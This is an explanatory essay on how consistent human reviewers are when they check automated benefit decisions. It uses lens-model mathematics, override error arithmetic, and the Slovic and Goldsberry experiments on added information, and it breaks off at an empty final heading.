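# Human Consistency, Added Information and the Review of Automated Decisions

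## What consistent judgement means and what a reviewer of automated decisions does

In the study of human judgement, consistency is how far one person gives the same judgement on the same case at different times. Older papers call it reliability. Researchers have tested it in doctors and magistrates, among others. It now matters to public administration too, because agencies let software make or draft decisions about people and then ask a member of staff, the reviewer, to check them. A reviewer can change the automated recommendation or decision, and a reviewer's decision to replace the system's output is called an override.

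An imaginary official in a benefits office reviews claims for help with rent that software has marked for refusal. The software compares each applicant's declared income with tax records and marks the claim if the figures fall outside the rules. The official either confirms the refusal or overrides it and grants the claim. In March she reviews a hundred files. In late April her manager puts ten of them back in her queue, changing only the reference numbers, and she does not recognise them. She decides seven as she did in March, but she refuses two claims that she had granted and grants one that she had refused.

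One real system of this kind is the digital programme South Africa introduced in 2020 to identify who qualified for its Social Relief of Distress grant. The country's High Court later found the automated vetting unconstitutional, and the government has appealed, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

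### Consistency, accuracy and agreement

If the rules allow only one right answer per claim, then one of two opposite decisions on the same file must be wrong. So the official made at least three mistakes in her twenty decisions on those ten files, and the manager knows this without knowing the right answer to any of them. (Where the rules leave real discretion, both answers might be defensible, though the claimant's rent still depended on the month of the decision.) This makes measuring consistency useful in practice, because in benefits work the correct answer may emerge only at a tribunal, if at all. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) calls consistency a "silver standard" to fall back on when nobody can measure accuracy, which is how closely judgements match the true outcome or correct answer.

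The seven matching pairs prove much less than the three mismatches. Suppose the official wrongly believes that the rules count a one-off back payment from an employer as monthly income. She will refuse every such claimant in March and again in April, and she will be wrong each time. Software with a fixed formula is the extreme case, because it always returns the same output for the same file. If its income thresholds are out of date, it applies the wrong thresholds to everybody. An official who confirmed every refusal without reading the file would also pass the manager's test. For this reason, Mellers and colleagues pair consistency with discrimination, by which they mean giving different judgements to cases that differ.

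Agreement is how far two or more reviewers give the same judgement on the same case. Two officials can each be consistent and still disagree on a third of their files, because one accepts a landlord's letter as proof of rent and the other wants a signed tenancy agreement. They can also agree for a poor reason, such as both deferring to the software.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call both sorts of variation noise, which Harvard Law School's *Noise*, a page about their book, defines as variability in judgements that should be identical. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book, distinguishes level noise, the difference in average severity between judges, from occasion noise, the variation in one judge's decisions on the same case from day to day. Only occasion noise is a failure of consistency in the sense used here. A claimant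 has reason to mind both, but they have different remedies. A written rule about proof of rent would settle the disagreement over landlords' letters, but it might not help an official who decides the same case differently in March and April.

### Random error and bias

The difference between bias and random error is easier to see in amounts than in yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the official has to estimate a claimant's monthly income from messy bank statements, and the true figure is £900. If she could do this many times without remembering her earlier answers, her estimates might range from £880 to £1,040 and average £960. The £60 gap between her average and the true figure is bias, also called systematic error, and the scatter around £960 is random error. Averaging many independent estimates reduces the random error towards zero but doesn't change the bias. Kahneman makes this point about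 repeated measurements of a line in an interview with Thought Economics. Bias in this sense need not involve prejudice, although prejudice against a group of claimants would produce it.

A repeat test therefore detects random error but not bias. It also requires a set of judgements, because a single wrong estimate of £960 could come from either random error or bias.

The test also requires that the case stay the same, which matters a good deal once information starts to vary. The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* gives the example of a fingerprint analyst. If the analyst looks at the same print twice, with no other information, and reaches two different conclusions, that is noise. If the analyst changes the conclusion after hearing that the ballistics evidence points elsewhere, that is bias, because the ballistics evidence has no bearing on whether the prints match. Similarly, a colleague's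 note in the file that reads "seems dishonest" may make the benefits official more likely to refuse a claim, even though it contains no information about the claimant's income. But if she changes her decision because a new payslip has arrived, she may be right to do so.

To find out how extra information affects consistency, a researcher has to repeat both the thin file and the thick file, then compare how often people change their answers on each. Counting the changes between the thin file and the thick one is not enough. The judges also must not notice the repeats, or they may remember their earlier answers. Mellers and colleagues describe a typical design, in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 written cases. Five of the cases appeared twice, and the measure of consistency was the gap between a doctor's two estimates for the same patient.

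### Cues, explanations and private information

A cue is one item of information available to someone making a judgement, such as a declared income or the date of a tenancy. The term comes from a tradition in psychology that also produced the lens model, a statistical description that relates both the judgement and the true outcome to the same cues. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to people who oversee automated systems. In this account, the overseer searches for cues that something has gone wrong, and a cue is useful only if it is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Adding a cue to a file makes it available, but also gives the reviewer more to notice and interpret.

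An office that says it has given its reviewers "more information" may have done any of three things. It may have added cues, so that a file with five items now has fifteen, some of which will repeat each other (such as a payslip and a bank credit for the same wage). It may have improved the cues without lengthening the file, for instance by replacing the claimant's own estimate of earnings with the employer's payroll figure. Or it may have explained the system's output, for instance by adding a note that the software refused the claim because declared income was £310 below the tax record.

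Unlike cues, explanations usually rest on data that the system already had, and often on data that the reviewer had too. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues that an explanation can help only if it lets a person use information about the case that they had not already used. The extra line about the £310 gap could change the official's decision if she had missed the gap on page nine, but it would not help her if she had already spotted it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, cautions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that explanations tend to clarify how a system handles routine cases and may not expose its limits in unusual ones, where a reviewer most needs help.

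Private information means relevant facts that the reviewer has and the automated system does not. For example, a claimant may have told the official by phone that the income on the tax record came from a job that ended in January. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) uses X for the information that both the algorithm and the expert have, and U for the information that only the expert has. An expert may use X badly and predict worse than the algorithm overall, yet still have information in U that no algorithm could recover from X. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) therefore proposes testing whether human judgement improves on the best algorithm that an organisation could feasibly use, rather than whether people beat the algorithm on average.

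Reviewers do not always know which of their facts the algorithm lacks. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) notes that in many settings people are unsure what information the algorithm has. An official who counts several late documents against a claimant, unaware that the software has already done so, counts the same cue twice.

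### Where the reviewer stands

Human involvement can begin well before any individual decision. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, counts officers who give feedback to a model in training, and boards that choose which tools to buy, as involved. Reviewers of individual decisions work under four main arrangements, and what they must do to be useful depends on the arrangement.

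In the loosest arrangement, the software advises and the person decides. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) models an algorithm that either recommends one of two options or makes no recommendation. The person combines this response with any private information and then chooses, and may have different goals from the designer. To add value, the person has to give the advice roughly the weight it deserves and depart from it when they know something relevant that it leaves out.

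Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses an unusual form of review when people ask for money before their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a model refers high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines them. The employee sees no risk rating and isn't told that a model made the referral, and the department mixes in control cases. The employee therefore cannot defer to a score or learn anything from one. In November 2026 the department was testing a model that selects existing claims for review, again with staff making the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

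The imaginary official works under the approval arrangement, in which the software has already reached a result that takes effect only when she confirms it. Her job is to find the wrong refusals and leave the correct ones alone. If she overrides a correct refusal, she creates an error that would not have existed without her, and if she does this often enough, the office would do better without her review. Some systems can help by referring the files they handle badly to a person. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that alerts an operator when income records conflict with the declared income.

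Where volumes are too high for that, reviewers check a sample, often after the decisions have taken effect. This does little for claimants whose files they don't check, but it lets them measure how often the system errs and see what kind of error it makes, so that somebody can fix it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, suggests in *Human review* that organisations document the sampling method, sample size and target accuracy, and keep a log of overrides.

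An inconsistent reviewer can misjudge how often the software is wrong. Suppose the software refuses 1,000 claims, 20 of them wrongly. A reviewer who catches all 20 but also faults 5 per cent of the 980 sound refusals will report 69 errors, more than three times the true number. A larger sample does not help, because when real errors are rare, most of the reviewer's mistakes are on sound decisions and raise the count. If the reviewer grows stricter between spring and autumn, the software will also seem to have got worse.

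In an appeals system, a person reviews an automated decision only after the claimant objects. The minister Andrew Western told Parliament in a written answer (*Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026) that the department tells claimants when it has automated a decision in their case and how to ask for a person to review it. An appeal often brings facts that the software never had. *The Value of Context* (2024) observes that however many inputs an algorithm takes, there are always more circumstances that could be relevant. The reviewer adds value by using those facts to make a new decision, which is different from checking that the software followed its rules. The reviewer never sees wrongful refusals that claimants accept, or wrongful grants.

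### When more information should help

Information is only part of what these reviewers need. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the result, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes being able to stay attentive) and intentions that fit the role. A thicker file can add to an official's knowledge, but it doesn't give her the power to change the result if her manager forbids overrides, and it may make it harder for her to stay attentive if she has four minutes per claim.

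The main remaining question is when giving a reviewer more information makes the review more dependable. For an ideal reasoner, more information should always help, or at least do no harm. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) relies on the standard result that additional private information cannot increase the expected squared error of someone who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Such a person could always ignore the new information and answer as before, so having it cannot make the best available answer worse on average.

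People have no such guarantee. They may give too much weight to a vivid but uninformative cue, and they may weight it differently in April than in March. The same added information could even help and hurt at once. Ten more pages of bank statements might let the official catch a wrongful refusal that she would otherwise have confirmed, but they would also give her ten more pages in which she could notice something different the next time she reviews the file.

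## The mathematics of consistency, accuracy and overrides

Whether those ten extra pages help on balance depends on how much they reveal about the claimant, how well the official weighs them and how consistently she does so. The lens model includes a numerical measure of each of these factors.

### The lens model

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who studied perception, set out the model in 1952, developing an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider. People cannot perceive a distant object directly, so they infer it from cues, much as a lens brings scattered rays to a point. Kenneth Hammond carried the idea over to clinical judgement in 1955. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, describe Hammond's study, in which ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a psychologist's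 estimates and the patients' results on a standard IQ test was 0.47. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers lie on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.)

To see what goes into such a figure, suppose the benefits official estimates the monthly income of 200 claimants, and payroll records later reveal the true amounts. An analyst takes the numerical cues in the files, such as declared income, bank credits and weekly hours, and fits two formulas to them. Each formula multiplies every cue by a weight and adds up the results. The outcome formula has the weights that best reproduce the true incomes, and the judgement formula has the weights that best reproduce the official's estimates. The analyst can then calculate five correlations:

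- ra is accuracy, the correlation between her estimates and the true incomes. Much of the literature calls it achievement.
- Re is predictability, the correlation between the true incomes and the predictions of the outcome formula.
- Rs is linear consistency, the correlation between her estimates and the predictions of the judgement formula.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas.
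- C is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas, meaning the part of the true incomes that the outcome formula misses and the part of her estimates that the judgement formula misses.

In 1964 Ledyard Tucker gave the equation that connects them its standard form:

ra = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

The derivation starts by rescaling the true incomes and the estimates so that each has a variance of 1, then splits each into the part its formula predicts and the part left over. The predicted parts have standard deviations of Re and Rs, so their covariance is G·Re·Rs. The leftover parts have standard deviations of √(1−Re²) and √(1−Rs²), so their covariance is C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²). Leftovers from a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the same cues, so the cross terms are zero and the two covariances add up to ra.

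When C is zero, accuracy is the product of matching, predictability and linear consistency. None of the three can exceed 1, so accuracy cannot exceed the smallest of them.

Low accuracy can have different causes. Kaufmann, in *Flesh on the bones*, lists one judge with an accuracy of 0.14 in a task where the cues predicted the outcome almost perfectly (Re = 0.98). That judge had a matching (G) of 0.54 and a linear consistency (Rs) of 0.26. Another judge reached 0.27 in a task where a linear formula could predict almost nothing from the cues (Re = 0.02). This judge's G of 0.70 and Rs of 0.62 together contributed less than 0.01 to accuracy, and Kaufmann calculates that a C of 0.34 accounts for the rest. Greater consistency would have helped the first judge but made almost no difference to the second.

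Researchers often assume that C is zero, which is reasonable when they have generated the outcomes themselves from a linear rule. Outside the laboratory, C may differ from zero. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give two possible reasons, which are that the analyst has left out a variable or that the cues work in a nonlinear way. Suppose a claimant tells the official by phone about a lost job, and the official lowers her estimate of the claimant's income. The analyst's cues don't include the call, so her adjustment is part of the leftover part of her estimates, where it correlates with the leftover part of the true incomes.

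A positive C can raise accuracy considerably. With G = 0.90, Re = 0.70 and Rs = 0.85, accuracy is 0.54 when C is zero and 0.65 when C is 0.3. If the official instead applied her own judgement formula without any deviation, Rs would rise to 1 and her accuracy would be G·Re, or 0.63. This is slightly below 0.65 because the gain from consistency would not fully offset the loss of the information from her phone calls.

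Leaving out a cue can also distort G. In simulations, *Unbiasing the Measurement of Judgment Accuracy* finds that the usual method, which fits a separate formula for each judge, can give badly biased values of G when the analyst omits cues or interactions or gets the shape of a relationship wrong. A model that estimates all the judges together does much better. A low G on a thick file might therefore reflect the analyst's poor choice of formula as well as the judge's poor weighting.

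### Linear consistency and repeated cases

Rs measures consistency only indirectly, and it can be low for someone who is perfectly consistent. Suppose the official ignores bank credits below £50 and counts larger ones in full. Even if she applies this rule identically in March and April, Rs will be below 1 because no single weight on bank credits can reproduce the rule. Rs will also be below 1 if she relies on something in the file that the analyst didn't code.

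The direct measure of consistency is test–retest consistency, the correlation between a person's judgements of the same cases on two occasions. Goldsberry (1983), in *In Search of the Components of Task Induced Judgment Decrements*, recorded both this and Rs. Students rated 80 imaginary applicants for a secretarial job in each session, after ten practice ratings, and some profiles appeared both early and late in the session. Goldsberry called the correlation between the early and late ratings "reliability" and called Rs, a later term, "control". She generated the correct ratings with a linear rule, so Re was 1 and the equation simplified to ra = G·Rs.

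Rs and the test–retest correlation constrain each other. Rs² is the share of the variance in the judgements that a linear rule explains. If random error on the two occasions is independent, the test–retest correlation is the share that is stable for any reason, including the linear part, so Rs² cannot exceed it. For example, if an official has a test–retest correlation of 0.81 and an Rs of 0.80, the linear rule accounts for 64 per cent of the variance in her estimates and random error for 19 per cent. The remaining 17 per cent is stable but comes from nonlinear rules or uncoded cues. An analyst who looked only at Rs would wrongly attribute all 36 per cent of the variance outside the linear rule to inconsistency.

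The random part can enter when the official acquires information or when she processes it. *Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill* (Stewart and Lusk, 1994) treats the reliability of these two steps separately. If she adds up the same bank credits to £310 in March and £370 in April, she has acquired the cue unreliably. If she gets £310 both times but gives it more weight in April, she has processed it unreliably. A clearer layout might fix the first problem without affecting the second.

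A formula with more cues fits any set of judgements better, even random ones, which can mislead anyone comparing files with few cues to files with many. If an analyst fits four cues to 78 random ratings, Rs will average about 0.2. With ten cues and 20 ratings, it will average about 0.7. Unless the analyst corrects for this, adding cues inflates Rs and can hide a real loss of consistency.

### When extra cues pay

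Suppose that with a thin file the official has a matching of 0.90 and a linear consistency of 0.85, and that the cues give a predictability of 0.70. Her manager adds cues, which raises predictability to 0.80. But the official weights the longer list less well, so G falls to 0.80, and she applies her weights less steadily, so Rs falls to 0.78. With C at zero in both cases, her accuracy changes as follows:

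thin file: 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.54

thick file: 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.78 = 0.50

The thick file contains more information about income, and she makes worse estimates from it. Writing G′, Re′ and Rs′ for the values with the thick file, the extra cues raise accuracy only if G′·Re′·Rs′ is greater than G·Re·Rs. Rearranged, this gives the break-even condition:

Re′/Re > (G·Rs)/(G′·Rs′)

Here the right-hand side is 0.765/0.624, or about 1.23. The added cues would have had to raise predictability by 23 per cent, to 0.86, to keep the official's accuracy unchanged, but they raised it by only 14 per cent. Because Re cannot exceed 1, added information can compensate for only a limited fall in the product of G and Rs. If Re starts at 0.70, that limit is a fall of 30 per cent.

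These figures are invented, and the outcome is sensitive to them. If linear consistency (Rs) had stayed at 0.85, accuracy would have risen slightly, from 0.536 to 0.544, despite the worse matching. This case is relevant because Karelaia and Hogarth, who pooled lens-model studies, found lower matching in tasks with more than three cues but no correlation between Rs and the number of cues.

The terms may not change independently either. Kaufmann cites work by Brehmer and by Harvey in which people judged less reliably when the task was less predictable. If that holds for files too, a strong new cue, such as the employer's payroll figure, might make the official more consistent as well as better informed. A weak cue would add reading without improving consistency.

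### Overlapping cues

How far a new cue raises Re depends on what the file already contains. Take two cues that each have a correlation of r with the outcome and a correlation of ρ with each other. They are equally valid, so the best formula weights them equally, and it is enough to look at their sum. In standard units, the sum has a covariance of 2r with the outcome and a variance of 2(1+ρ). Squaring the covariance and dividing by the variance gives the squared correlation:

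R² = 2r²/(1+ρ)

If each cue has a correlation of r = 0.5 with the outcome, one cue alone gives R = 0.50. Adding a second cue that is uncorrelated with the first raises R to 0.71. If the two cues have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, as a payslip and a bank credit for the same wage easily might, R reaches only 0.56.

Adding more cues of the same kind doesn't help much. For k such cues the formula becomes R² = k·r²/(1+(k−1)ρ), and ten cues with correlations of 0.6 among themselves bring R to 0.63. An unlimited number would bring it to 0.65, which is still less than two unrelated cues achieve. An official with ten such documents may feel that they corroborate one another, but documents that draw on the same payroll entry will agree whether or not the entry is right.

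However, overlap makes poor weighting less harmful. If the official ignores one of two equally valid cues, G falls to 0.71 when the cues are unrelated but only to 0.89 when their correlation is 0.6. Overlapping cues can also stand in for one another, as a bank credit can when a payslip is missing. Kaufmann repeats Hammond's example of pigeons, which navigate by the sun and seem to switch to a magnetic compass under full cloud.

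### How random error caps accuracy

Suppose each of the official's estimates is the sum of a stable part, which she would reproduce on any occasion, and a random error. The test–retest correlation, rtt, is then the stable part's share of the total variance. The random error is uncorrelated with the claimant's true income, so only the stable part can contribute to accuracy. Even if the stable part tracked true income perfectly, the correlation between her estimates and true income would be only the square root of rtt. Kaufmann gives the same rule for psychological measurement in general, where the maximum validity is the square root of the reliability.

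An rtt of 0.49 therefore caps accuracy at 0.70, and an rtt of 0.81 caps it at 0.90. In one study that Kaufmann reports, Athanasou and Cooksey mixed 20 repeated scenarios in with 100 others, and individual judges' test–retest correlations ran from 0.20 to 0.99. The least consistent judge could not have had an accuracy above 0.45, however well they understood the task. If the "true" outcome is another fallible judgement, such as a doctor's diagnosis or a tribunal's ruling, the cap falls to the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

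The cap is loose for most judges. Someone with an rtt of only 0.49 could in principle reach an accuracy of 0.70, well above the 0.47 of Hammond's median psychologist. Low consistency rules out high accuracy, but poor cues or poor matching often keep people well below the cap.

Averaging repeated judgements raises it. If the official estimates the same income k times, the stable part stays the same and the variance of the random error falls to 1/k of its former size. The reliability of the average is then

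k·rtt/(1+(k−1)·rtt)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. From an rtt of 0.49, two estimates give a reliability of 0.66 and a cap of 0.81, while four give 0.79 and a cap of 0.89. Actual accuracy rises in the same proportion. If a single estimate has an accuracy of 0.50, the average of two has 0.58 and the average of four 0.64. The limit is 0.71, because averaging leaves her stable mistakes in place. (Repeated judgements behave exactly like overlapping cues. Put r = 0.50 and ρ = 0.49 into the formula for k cues and the same accuracies come out.)

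The cap requires the random errors to be uncorrelated with the stable part, with the outcome and with each other across the two occasions. Spearman–Brown also requires every repeat to have the same error variance and the same stable part. If an official remembers her March figure and writes it down again in April, her rtt will be near 1, but the average of her two estimates will be no better than either. *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability* (2025) points out that the coefficient also assumes perfect stability. If she attends a training course between the two estimates and corrects a mistake, her rtt will drop although her work has improved.

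### When overrides raise accuracy

The official ultimately has to refuse or grant each claim, and a correlation is an incomplete guide to those decisions. If she overestimated every income by £60, her ra would not change, but her estimates would put some eligible claimants over the limit. (Stewart and Lusk include two bias terms in their decomposition because the score they analyse penalises errors of level.) For yes-or-no decisions, counting is simpler.

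Let e be the system's error rate. The reviewer's hit rate, h, is the share of the system's errors that she overrides, and her false-alarm rate, f, is the share of its correct outputs that she overrides. If there are only two possible decisions, every override of an error corrects it and every override of a correct output creates one. The change in accuracy from review is therefore

e·h − (1−e)·f

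Suppose the software gets 10 per cent of its decisions wrong, and the reviewer has a hit rate of 50 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. In 1,000 files, she corrects 50 of the 100 errors and spoils 90 of the 900 correct decisions, so accuracy falls from 90 to 86 per cent. She can tell wrong decisions from correct ones to some degree, since she is five times as likely to override a wrong one, but correct decisions are nine times as common, so she spoils more than she corrects.

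Review raises accuracy only if f is below h·e/(1−e), and this limit tightens as the system improves:

| System's error rate | Highest tolerable false-alarm rate with a 50% hit rate | Highest tolerable false-alarm rate with a 90% hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

So if an office buys better software and keeps the same reviewers, their review can go from improving decisions to making them worse. The table may even overstate how well the reviewers would do, since it holds the hit rate fixed. If the new software has eliminated the obvious mistakes, the remaining ones could be harder to catch.

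Equivalently, more than half of a reviewer's overrides must be right. In the example, 50 out of 140 were right. An office that logs overrides and later learns the correct answers can check this without knowing e, h or f.

Inconsistency lowers accuracy mainly by raising f, the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overrides. When e is 10 per cent, a reviewer who catches half the errors and overrides only 2 per cent of the correct decisions raises accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. Suppose she also slips at random on one file in twenty, doing the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. She still catches 50 per cent of the errors, because she gains as many catches from slips as she loses. But her false-alarm rate rises to 6.8 per cent, and her review now lowers accuracy by 1.1 points. If her slips are independent, she would still repeat her own decision on about 90 per cent of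 files in a retest.

The same arithmetic applies to a longer case file. Suppose ten more pages raise the hit rate from 50 to 60 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 2 to 4 per cent. The reviewer catches more wrongful refusals, but the gain from review falls from 3.2 points to 2.4, because at this error rate a ten-point rise in the hit rate offsets a rise of only 1.1 points in the false-alarm rate.

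Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, but a benefits office may consider some worse than others. If a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful grant, then in the original example the reviewer prevents 150 units of harm and causes 90. Her review of the refusals is then worthwhile even though it lowers accuracy by 4 points. The formula still applies with e·h multiplied by three, a weight that someone has to choose.

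### Broken legs and private information

Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose 1954 book made the case for formulas over clinical judgement, also gave the best-known argument for overriding a formula. In his example, a sociologist's equation gives a probability of 0.90 that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken a leg, any sensible person would override the equation.

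The broken-leg example is persuasive because the fact is indisputable, nearly decisive, and too rare for anyone to have built it into the equation. Most facts that tempt a reviewer to override are weaker. To justify an override on grounds of accuracy, a fact must make it more likely than not that the system is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the fact must be more than (1−e)/e times as common among the system's errors as among its correct outputs, where e is the system's error rate. If e is 10 per cent, the fact must be more than nine times as common among the errors.

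Suppose a documented job loss appears in 20 per cent of wrongful refusals and 1 per cent of correct ones. Among 1,000 refusals, an official who overrides whenever she sees one will correct 20 errors and create 9. Now suppose that 60 per cent of wrongly refused claimants sound sincere on the phone, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Sincerity is evidence of an error, since it is twice as common among the wrongly refused, but an official who overrides because of it will correct 60 errors and create 270. If the system were more accurate, the job-loss rule would also create more errors than it corrected. With e at 2 per cent, the threshold is 49, and the rule would correct 4 errors and create about 10.

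If a system is right more than half the time, a reviewer who knows nothing beyond its output can only reduce accuracy by overriding it. Among files with the same output, she could not tell errors from correct decisions, so she would override both at the same rate. With h and f both equal to p, the formula reduces to −p·(1−2e), which is negative for any such system. Her best policy would be never to override, even if she were diligent and perfectly consistent.

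The reviewer needs information about the outcome that the output does not already contain. This includes private information, but also anything more she can learn from the system's own inputs. A bare refusal does not show whether the claimant's income was £2 or £2,000 over the limit, so a reviewer may learn something by looking at the inputs. She may also notice that the software has applied last year's threshold. But where the task is to predict how people will behave and a good formula exists, she can add little by re-examining the same inputs. Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, state as a general rule that statistical formulas predict at least as reliably as human experts, and typically more so, when both have the same evidence. A reviewer of such a system will mostly have to rely on facts the system never received.

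Even those facts are worth only what they add. Let the system's prediction have a correlation of a with the outcome, let a private cue have a correlation of v with it, and let the two have a correlation of ρ with each other. The best combination of the two raises R² above the system's own a² by

(v − a·ρ)²/(1−ρ²)

When a = 0.7 and v = 0.4, a private cue unrelated to the system's prediction raises R from 0.70 to 0.81. If the cue has a correlation of 0.5 with the prediction, R stays at 0.70 to two decimal places, because the prediction already includes nearly all the cue's useful information. For example, the official might hear about rent arrears by phone and believe this is new information, when the arrears mostly reflect the low income already in the system's data.

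A private fact can also lose its value without any change in the reviewer. If the agency adds a field for recent job loss to the claim form and the software uses it properly, the official will still learn about the job loss from her phone calls, but it will no longer give her a reason to override.

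## Experiments that give judges more information

In the invented example of the thick file, the official weighted the longer list of cues less well and less steadily, and she lost more accuracy from this than she gained from the new cues. To test whether real people also become less steady with more information, Paul Slovic gave racing experts repeated cases at different levels of information in the early 1970s. Betty Goldsberry did this with students a decade later.

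### Handicappers who judged races twice

A handicapper predicts the results of horse races from the horses' published records. Slovic, a psychologist at the Oregon Research Institute, expected handicappers to show how people in other fields cope with masses of figures. He described the study to investment researchers while it was still under way. In that talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (Slovic, 1973), he argued that people depart from policies they mean to follow, partly because their goals shift as they win or lose money and partly because of random error and bias in their thinking.

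A post on an investors' blog, *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), reproduces the passage about the races. Slovic chose eight handicappers for their expertise and showed each of them a list of 88 variables, such as the jockey's record and the number of days since the horse last ran. Each handicapper picked the five variables he would want if he could have only five, then did the same for 10, 20 and 40. According to the CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter written for intelligence analysts, the handicappers then ranked the top five horses in 40 past races, with nothing in the data to identify the horses. They ranked each race four times, first with five items of data per horse, then with 10, 20 and 40.

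To measure consistency, Slovic compared each handicapper's rankings of the same race on two occasions. He recorded how often the handicapper named a different winner, how many of the five places changed, and how far the horses moved in total. All three measures were higher when the handicappers had more information.

The agreement between the three counts adds little evidence, because all three describe the same pairs of rankings. A handicapper who names a new winner has also changed at least one place and moved at least one horse. The counts therefore amount to one finding about eight people, and two or three erratic handicappers could produce a similar average.

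Collins reports in *Additional information* that the handicappers picked the winner 17 per cent of the time on average, both with five variables and with 40. Chance would give 10 per cent. Three of the eight became less accurate with more information, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same. But 17 per cent of 40 races is only about seven winners, so a race or two could move a handicapper from one group to another. The split is therefore weak evidence that extra information harms some experts and helps others.

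If accuracy really held steady while consistency fell, the stable part of the handicappers' judgement must have tracked the results more closely when they had more variables, because random error lowers accuracy. The handicappers would then have used some of the useful information in the extra variables but lost the benefit to random error. Averaging two of a handicapper's 40-variable rankings would have recovered some of that benefit. The sample is too small to distinguish this possibility from no real change.

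### Students who rated job applicants

Goldsberry had three times as many participants, and she had computed the correct answer to every case. Her 24 psychology students came for three sessions about a week apart and rated imaginary secretaries from three, four or five skill scores, doing any arithmetic in their heads. She told half the students only which skills mattered most and gave the other half the exact weights, which for three scores were 0.5 for typing, 0.3 for language and 0.2 for clerical skill.

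Goldsberry called matching "knowledge", and her averages, in the terms used here, were as follows:

| Cues | Accuracy | Matching (G) | Linear consistency (Rs) | Test–retest, all students | Test–retest, told the order only | Test–retest, given the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

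The number of cues had a statistically significant effect on every measure. Overall, test–retest consistency fell between three cues and four and then stopped falling. The 12 students who knew only the order of importance were least consistent with four cues, while the 12 who knew the exact weights were least consistent with five. Goldsberry did not interpret this pattern, because test–retest consistency explained almost none of the variation in accuracy beyond what matching and linear consistency explained. The figures are evidence that consistency drops after three cues, but not that it keeps dropping with each new cue.

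Part of the drop may occur because weighted averages of unrelated scores cluster closer to the middle of the scale as more scores are included. If each skill score has a variance of 1, the correct ratings under Goldsberry's weights have a variance of 0.38 with three cues, 0.34 with four and 0.22 with five. Suppose a student's ratings vary as much as the correct ones, and her error in marking the scale is the same size whatever the number of cues. An error large enough to produce a test–retest correlation of 0.90 with three cues would produce 0.89 with four and 0.84 with five. The observed correlation with five cues was 0.83, which is close to the calculated value, so it need not mean that the students found five cues confusing. The observed correlation with four cues was also 0.83, which is lower than the calculated 0.89.

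The students' accuracy suffered at least as much from poor weighting. Matching fell from 0.97 to 0.84, even among students who had the correct weights in front of them, and the group with the weights was no more accurate overall than the group without them. Goldsberry suggests that exact weights added to an already heavy mental load, or that people simplify them to a rank order anyway. Since the other group already knew the rank order, the experiment tested only the value of exact numbers, not how much an official would gain from learning which documents matter most.

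A larger obstacle to applying these results to a real file is that Goldsberry recalculated the correct rating from whichever scores the students saw, so three scores predicted it perfectly, and so did five. The extra scores gave the students more work but no more information about a fixed outcome. In an office, a document missing from the file would still be relevant to whether the claimant qualifies.

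A rough calculation can correct this if we treat the five-cue formula as the true measure of a good secretary. A student who saw only Goldsberry's three cues, and used them as well as her students did, would have had an accuracy of about 0.72, against the 0.74 that the students achieved with all five. The benefit of the extra information would have only slightly outweighed the added difficulty of using it. If the three cues had instead been typing and two of the three skills tied for second place, the student's accuracy would have been about 0.80, higher than with all five.

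Goldsberry's second experiment kept the number of cues at four and varied the time. Forty-eight students had 15, 10 or 5 seconds for each applicant. Averaged over four groups with different weighting rules, test–retest consistency was 0.89, 0.87 and 0.80. The effect was clearest in the group whose rule was to weight the four scores equally. Its consistency fell from 0.94 to 0.72 as the time was shortened, while its matching stayed almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.97. These students knew the rule but could not apply it reliably in five seconds. An official who gets ten more pages but still has four minutes per claim faces more cues and has less time for each. Goldsberry's experiments tested those two pressures only separately.

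### Why people might become less consistent

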